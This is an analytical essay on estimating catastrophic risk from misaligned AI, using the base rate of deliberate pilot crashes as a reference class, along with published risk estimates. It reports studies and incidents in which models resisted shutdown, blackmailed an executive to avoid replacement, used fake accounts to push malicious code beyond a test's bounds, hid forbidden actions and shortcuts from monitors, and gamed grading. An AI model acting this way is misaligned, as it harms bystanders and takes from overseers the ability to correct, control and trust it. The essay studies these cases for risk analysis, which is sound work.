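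The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

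The model's apparent aim was still to finish the test. But a model that knowingly pushes harmful code onto a stranger counts as intending at least some harm, as does a suicidal pilot who knows that his passengers will die. The incident therefore falls between a violation and sabotage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the 2026 incidents partly to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. People also engage in motivated reasoning, for example when they persuade themselves that a rule doesn't apply today.

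Covert sabotage by a model pursuing its own lasting aim would most closely match deliberate harm by an insider, but there is much less evidence of this. Early versions of Mythos Preview hid some forbidden actions, but a worker may also hide a shortcut, and concealment alone doesn't show that the model had any aim beyond its task.

### The agentic misalignment study

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would act against the companies using them, according to highlights reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in invented companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Each model had a harmless business goal, then received information that the company either planned to replace it with a newer version or had changed its plans in a way that conflicted with that goal.

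Models from every developer turned to harmful insider behaviour in at least some cases when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both a goal conflict and replacement.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* is good evidence that models can choose serious harm without anyone asking for it, and it fits premises 3 and 4 of the argument for instrumental convergence. It is weaker evidence of a lasting aim, because the researchers supplied the goals and deliberately closed off the ethical ways to reach them. Anthropic reported that models preferred ethical options when they had any, and that it knew of no real cases of this kind at the time.

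It also isn't clear how seriously the models took the story. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in less than 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. This suggests that models may behave better when they suspect a test, so a reassuring result could be misleading. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their comparison, but have since disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

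### Test results and real frequencies

A blackmail rate of 96% doesn't mean that a model blackmails people in 96% of its work. The frequency in real use is roughly

P(situation) × P(act | situation),

and the study measured only the second factor. If such a situation arose in one session out of ten million, and models behaved as they did in the test, there would be about 96 cases in a billion sessions. If situations like this were a hundred times rarer, there would be about one. Researchers also tend to revise a scenario until it produces something interesting, which is sensible when looking for weaknesses but makes the result a poor sample of ordinary work.

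The rate of real incidents also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access during a security test, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A model reviewed the 9.2 million that automatic filters picked out, and this review found no further incidents as serious as those four. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one per 120 million. The AISI test produced bad behaviour in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

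None of these figures is the base rate for AI agents. The AISI figure describes one difficult task without safeguards. The figure of one in 120 million includes huge amounts of work in which a model had no opportunity to break into anything, and it relies on a search by another model that could have missed well-hidden cases. Airline statistics are easier to use because a pilot could deliberately crash the plane on nearly every flight. A comparable rate for AI would count only the sessions in which an agent could do serious harm, and nobody publishes that number.

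### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* tries to assess the danger without such a rate. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment in its models, and expects low harm from the misalignment it knows about. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this known misalignment seems to come from models trying to do their tasks well, and that Anthropic has found no evidence of a covert aim.

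Anthropic nevertheless raised its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The rating was "very low" in February and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the ratings are verbal, a forecaster can't turn the change into a number. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often, or misbehave in contexts that nobody has tried, and any of this could change suddenly as models grow.

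METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning more easily than the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

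METR had far more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both conclusions are about that date, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that the month between then and publication now seems like quite a while. A pilot's medical certificate can reasonably last a year because people change slowly, but a company may be using a much stronger model by the time outsiders finish reviewing the previous one.

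### Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's evidence from October 2026 also fits rule-breaking better than sabotage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

Training can also make rule-breaking harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model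 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the accidental penalty, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before.

The run was not part of any production model, so these percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon in use. They also don't show that the model decided to deceive anyone, since training can make silence more common without any plan behind it. The effect on detection is the same either way. In the formula, the penalty lowers *d* and leaves *h* the same or higher.

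### Self-replication and resistance to shutdown

An agent that could copy itself to other computers, or stop people from switching it off, would be much harder to remove. AISI reported in December 2025 that models' success on simplified tasks related to self-replication had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. According to URIBurner's summary, METR thought by early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them robust. Models have improved since then, so the finding about robustness may be out of date.

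Palisade Research found in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish a set of tasks, even when their instructions told them to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated one version of the test and found that models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the tasks. In that version at least, models that seemed to be preserving themselves were behaving like workers with conflicting orders. The difference might not matter to someone who had to stop such a model, but it matters for forecasting, because clearer instructions would not stop a model that had a lasting aim and acted to preserve itself.

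### Inspecting a model and deterring a person

Developers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, examine its internal activity, retrain it and test it again, which no employer can do with a person. The FBI could not rerun Hanssen's 1979 decision to see what would have changed it. Developers can also withdraw a dangerous model without a disciplinary hearing or trial. All of these abilities raise *d*, and some can lower *h* before anyone uses the model.

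Retraining and withdrawing AI models both have limits. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Retraining can correct faults that developers know about, but it may also teach a model to hide others. Companies also face commercial pressure to keep a popular model in use, because withdrawing it costs much more than dismissing one employee.

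Human operators have some restraints against deliberate harm that their employers did not have to build. Most people find it very hard to kill, and feel some sympathy for those around them. Pilots also have to pass medical examinations, and people with access to secrets are vetted. Fear of prison deters many people, although it has little effect on someone who intends to die. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, stopped for about five years after his wife found out, so shame or fear had some effect even on him.

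Models may have picked up some of this reluctance from human writing, which would help explain why those in Anthropic's 2025 study preferred ethical options when they had them. But we can't assume that they would be as reluctant as a person in a situation that neither their training nor human experience covers. Punishment is also hard to use as a deterrent. The threat of shutdown would matter only to a model that cared about what happened after the current task, and such a model would also have the most reason to conceal what it was doing.

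## What probability the accident record supports for misaligned AI

To estimate the yearly harm from misaligned AI, a forecaster needs at least five inputs: the number of agents, the chance that each one decides to cause harm, how far the agents share that chance, their reach and their persistence. If the harm from different acts simply adds up, the expected harm in a year is

*N* × *q* × *h* × *k*,

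where *N* is the number of agents, *q* is the chance that a given agent decides to act, *h* is the average harm from one act, and *k* is the average number of acts before someone removes the agent. Sharing is missing from the formula because it leaves the average number of acts unchanged.

Of these inputs, accident records give a usable value only for *q*, and only for human operators. Their value for *h* is less useful because recorded harm is limited by roughly the size of the aircraft or plant. For a suicidal pilot *k* is one, but that value does not apply to an agent that survives its first attempt. *N* has to come from AI companies. The records contain almost no evidence about sharing, because no two pilots have the same brain and the evidence that pilots copy one another is weak.

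### Ten million AI agents

Suppose that 10 million AI agents run for a year, and that a harmful act kills one person on average, since few of the agents control anything as dangerous as an airliner. We can set *q* to 5 deliberate disasters per 10 million pilot-years, the rate calculated earlier from the two airline crashes with official findings.

On a per-agent reading, each agent has its own separate chance of acting. We would expect five acts and five deaths a year, with between two and eight acts in about nine years out of ten. No year would come anywhere near the eight million or so deaths that Steinhardt's definition of a catastrophe requires.

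On a per-model reading, the rate applies once, to the single model that all 10 million agents run on. In any year there is a 1 in 2 million chance that the model is disposed to cause harm, and if it is, every agent acts and 10 million people die. The expected toll is still five deaths a year, but all of it comes from a very small chance of a catastrophe.

Many arrangements fall between these two:

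| Separate dispositions | Agents sharing each one | Yearly chance of at least one event | Deaths in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 10 million |

The row with 10,000 dispositions might describe companies whose agents behave differently because their instructions and tools differ. The row with ten might describe ten models from rival developers, if those models had nothing in common. The average is five deaths a year in every row.

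The pilots' record can't help a forecaster choose a row. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the per-model reading against the per-agent reading, after seeing some evidence, are

odds before × P(evidence | per-model) / P(evidence | per-agent).

Both readings imply the same thing about pilots, since every pilot is both one agent and one disposition. The fraction is therefore 1, so the odds don't change, and another century of airline flying wouldn't change them either. Evidence about AI systems can change the odds, and some of it already counts against both extremes. In Anthropic's reruns of one security incident, 80% of runs included harmful action. Independent agents would agree far less often than that, but the agreement was still not perfect, even in identical circumstances.

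*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to describe this kind of gap. Its example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The difference reflects our ignorance of the three unseen sides, which a single probability such as 1/3 would hide. In these terms, the pilots' record gives a Belief of zero that AI agents share a dangerous disposition, and a Plausibility of one.

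### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the same 10 million agents and assumes a beta of 10%, meaning that a tenth of each agent's chance of acting comes from a cause that affects all of them. This gives five expected deaths a year and a 1 in 20 million chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least eight million people. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range tried | Expected deaths per year | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
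|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1 million to 100 million | 0.5 to 50 | Practically zero to 1 in 20 million |
| Chance of acting, within the pilots' range | 0.05 to 3 per million | 0.5 to 30 | 1 in 200 million to 1 in 3.3 million |
| Chance of acting, if models differ from pilots | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 5 to 10,000 | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Beta | 0 to 100% | 5 throughout | Practically zero to 1 in 2 million |
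| Deaths per act | 0.01 to 163 | 0.05 to 815 | Practically zero to 1 in 20 million |
| Acts before removal | 1 to 10 | 5 to 50 | 1 in 20 million throughout |

The ranges are judgements, so the ranking depends partly on how wide we make them. Reach has the largest effect on expected deaths, which run from one every twenty years to 815 a year. The upper figure is based on the average toll of the suspected pilot crashes, 163 deaths. Beta has no effect on expected deaths, though it would if simultaneous acts overwhelmed the people responding to them. It does affect the chance of a catastrophe, which is practically zero without some sharing.

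Inputs can also combine. One million agents that each kill one person per act would fall short of the threshold for a catastrophe if each acted once, but would pass it if each acted ten times before anyone stopped them.

The largest effect on the chance of a catastrophe comes from the row in which models differ from pilots, and the accident record provides no limit for it. Even slight doubt about the transfer matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that a model's yearly chance of having a dangerous disposition is 1 in 2 million, like a pilot's, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is really 1 in 1,000. The average is

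0.99 × 1/2,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000,

or about 1 in 95,000, which is 21 times the pilots' rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting competition, Bates warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best single estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to show the whole spread of possibilities. The forecaster in the example could honestly report either 1 in 2 million, the most likely value, or 1 in 95,000, the average. The average is usually the better choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it takes the bad possibility into account.

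### The reference-class problem

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek describes the difficulty of assigning a probability to an event when the answer depends on how we classify it. One of his examples is John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, who wants to know his chance of living to 61. A table of deaths among Englishmen his age gives one answer, and a table for people with tuberculosis gives another. An AI agent can similarly be classed as a trusted operator, a piece of software or a new invention, and these classes have very different records.

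People usually raise this problem against those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects other accounts, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. If he is right, forecasters can't avoid the problem by ignoring base rates and relying on judgement, because they still have to decide which similarities to take seriously.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disputes that this is a problem, because a probability always depends on some model and different models can give different answers. That may settle the philosophical question, but someone setting a budget for AI safety still has to pick a model. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when we make many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case.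 An insurer makes millions of predictions and soon learns which classes work, but nobody can learn that way from a first AI catastrophe.

### Transferring the pilots' rate unchanged

The best argument for applying the pilots' rate to AI without adjustment is that it is based on counted crashes. Copying and wider access are reasons to raise the rate for AI, while testing and close monitoring are reasons to lower it. If a forecaster can't measure any of these effects, leaving the rate unchanged at least keeps them from adjusting it towards what they already believed.

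A forecaster who applies the rate unchanged still has to choose whether to count agents or models. This is the most important choice, because the same rate gives five small acts a year if we count agents and a 1 in 2 million chance of a catastrophe if we count models.

Estimating a rate also requires a definition of the event, and a definition from one field may not transfer to another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed how people in aviation, nuclear power and defence define loss of control, to find a definition that policymakers could use for AI. The review produced no definitive answer.

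Tests of AI models give another reason to doubt that the pilots' rate applies to AI. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the UK AI Security Institute's test in 21% of runs. That figure isn't comparable with the pilots' rate, because the model's acts were closer to rule-breaking than to murder. But it would be surprising if models that break rules so readily under pressure were exactly as unlikely as pilots to do serious harm on purpose.

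### Using the rate as a floor

A more cautious forecaster could treat the pilots' rate as a minimum and adjust upwards. Airlines select and examine their pilots, and most pilots are horrified by the idea of killing their passengers, yet a few have done it. If trusted human operators do this once in every two million pilot-years, it seems optimistic to expect a lower rate from AI systems, whose motives we understand much less well. The published counts also leave out unrecognised cases. On this view, AI systems' ability to be copied, their reach and their persistence can only raise the figure.

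But the rate might be too high even for badly misaligned AI agents, because most of the pilots seem to have wanted to die, and nothing suggests that AI models have a comparable motive. If all the known cases from 2006 to 2025 were suicides, there were no deliberate disasters with another motive in about 4.8 million pilot-years. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event, then gives a rate of about 0.1 per million pilot-years, a fifth of the rate in the example. Developers might also find and correct a dangerous disposition before releasing the model, which would lower the rate further.

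Even a reliable lower bound on the number of harmful acts would not give a lower bound on the chance of a catastrophe, because five small acts a year are compatible with no chance of catastrophe at all. To estimate that chance from the number of acts, the forecaster has to add values for sharing and reach from outside the accident record, and those values then determine most of the result.

Adjusting the pilots' rate is still better than using it unchanged, provided the forecaster shows each adjustment separately and allows some to be downward. The rate is then a starting estimate, and the evidence does not support calling it a floor.

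### Choosing another reference class

A third option is to set aside the pilot cases and look for past cases that include what people fear about AI. Freitas-Groff offers several, and the table shows his results for the 50 years after AI becomes more capable than people.

| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
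| Threatening inventions | Chance that the next one causes extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

He combines such classes in different ways and gets priors for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, largely because they depend on the method of averaging. For the class of new species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, is 0.5%. His prior for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control is much higher, with averages of 16% to 26%.

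New species are an appealing reference class because they include agents with their own aims that spread and persist. Carlsmith compares advanced AI to a second advanced species in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but in his original report he considers the comparison suggestive and far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control a good deal of how they train an AI model.

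We could also use AI's own record. Suppose developers have released 100 capable models and none has deliberately caused a disaster. The Jeffreys rule then gives a probability of 1 in 202 that the next model will, about 10,000 times the pilots' rate. The figure is so high mainly because 100 is a small number, and any other 100 cases without a disaster would give the same result.

The strongest objection to replacing pilots as a reference class is that each side can keep answering the other with whichever class suits it, which Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that surveying them at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair reason to survey many classes, but a weaker reason to discard one. Pilots provide some of the few cases in which someone trusted to run a dangerous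 system deliberately turned it against people, so discarding them loses evidence that asteroids and tractors can't replace.

Freitas-Groff's survey doesn't include deliberate operator events. Judging by his method, he would probably add them as another class with a modest weight. The nearest class he includes is product defects, where the share of products with a serious defect averages 2.3%, but he warns that such defects are probably quite unlike AI misalignment. He also recommends using odds to update a prior. For example, evidence 1,000 times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe would raise a prior of 1 in 2 million, the pilots' figure, to about 1 in 2,000.

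### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith doesn't start from a base rate. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

1. Developers can build AI systems that plan, understand the value of power and outperform the best people at important tasks (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
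3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

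Multiplying these gives his original estimate of 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain would get about 10% by multiplying his original figures for the other four.

He calls the numbers unstable and subjective. His results ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises. He also worries that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern.

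Splitting an argument into steps raises a problem similar to choosing a reference class, because the answer can depend on how we divide the argument. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which disaster happens only if four layers of protection all fail. If each layer has an even chance of failing, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But aligning a model is partly a way of overseeing it, so once alignment has failed, the remaining oversight probably has a less than even chance of working. If that chance were only 25%, the probability of disaster would rise to 9.4%. Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he had grown used to the longer version.

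Judging from his argument, deliberate operator events would probably change Carlsmith's estimate very little. No pilot has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage, and he puts even Chernobyl at about $770 billion. The events would be more relevant to step 5, which depends on whether people can stop a system that has begun to seek power. The flydubai passengers and crew did stop an attacker, and Carlsmith similarly expects people to catch weaker AI systems misbehaving first. But he warns that such early failures may become rarer simply because more capable systems are better at foreseeing which attempts people would catch. The accident record has no equivalent, because pilots who plan crashes don't become harder to stop with each generation.

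### Published estimates and the pilots' rate

Some recent estimates are higher. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period, counting 44 years to 2070, so that it can be compared with the per-model reading.

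| Estimate | Implied yearly chance | Multiple of 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff's lowest: 1 in 10,000 by 2070 | 1 in 440,000 | about 5 |
| Carlsmith in 2021: 5% by 2070 | 1 in 860 | 2,300 |
| Carlsmith in 2022: over 10% by 2070 | at least 1 in 420 | at least 4,800 |
| Freitas-Groff's highest: 1 in 6 by 2070 | 1 in 240 | 8,300 |
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | at least 1 in 95 | at least 21,000 |

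These estimates cover somewhat different outcomes, since Carlsmith's existential catastrophe could leave survivors. The multiples are also minimums, because they are calculated as if every dangerous shared disposition would end in catastrophe. If only one in ten did, each multiple would be ten times larger.

Anyone who agrees with Carlsmith must believe that a new model is thousands of times more likely than a pilot to turn against the people it works for. That isn't absurd, because humans have a long record of rarely murdering their companions, and we have much less experience with AI models. But the accident record neither supports a ratio of 5,000 nor rules it out, so the reasons for believing it have to come from evidence about AI.

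### Narayanan and Kapoor on policy without probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the comparison, at least as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past frequencies, a reliable model of the causes, or personal judgement. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class for AI extinction and find no dependable theory of it, which leaves only personal judgement.

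In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and experienced forecasters' was 0.38%. Months of trying to persuade each other changed few minds. Track records can't settle who was right either. If one forecaster always knew the true probability, and another did too but never gave an estimate below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts, scored by a standard rule, to be confident of telling which was better. This makes it very hard to choose between estimates of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 100.

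Counting crashes avoids this difficulty for pilots because the rate comes from events that happened, but applying that rate to AI reintroduces the difficulty.

Their later work focuses on preparing for harm rather than predicting it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) does not try to quantify the risks and treats accidents and misalignment as separate subjects. In their newsletter of the same name, they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over "the false comfort of prediction". Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than responses to demonstrated harm. They also consider it brittle to rely on one chokepoint, such as limiting who can obtain powerful models. In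 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they call alignment only one of many defences and resilience the most neglected.

Judging by how they treat other disasters, they would probably draw practical lessons from deliberate operator events but refuse to estimate a rate from them. Their 2026 argument about chokepoints concerns people who misuse AI, but it seems to apply equally well to a company whose agents all run on one model and check each other's work.

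Critics object that a government can't avoid judging how likely a risk is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large trials to draw on. It argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that we have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice.

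The example with 10 million agents shows why the size of the probability can matter. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance that a model has a dangerous disposition, at a cost of $1 billion a year. If that chance equaled the pilots' rate, the safeguard would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at $400 million each, far more than governments normally spend to save a life. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would save an average of 5,000 lives a year at $200,000 each, which would be good value. Narayanan and Kapoor advise looking for policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. That works for cheap precautions, such as keeping an agent's access narrow, but it would leave the government undecided about this safeguard.
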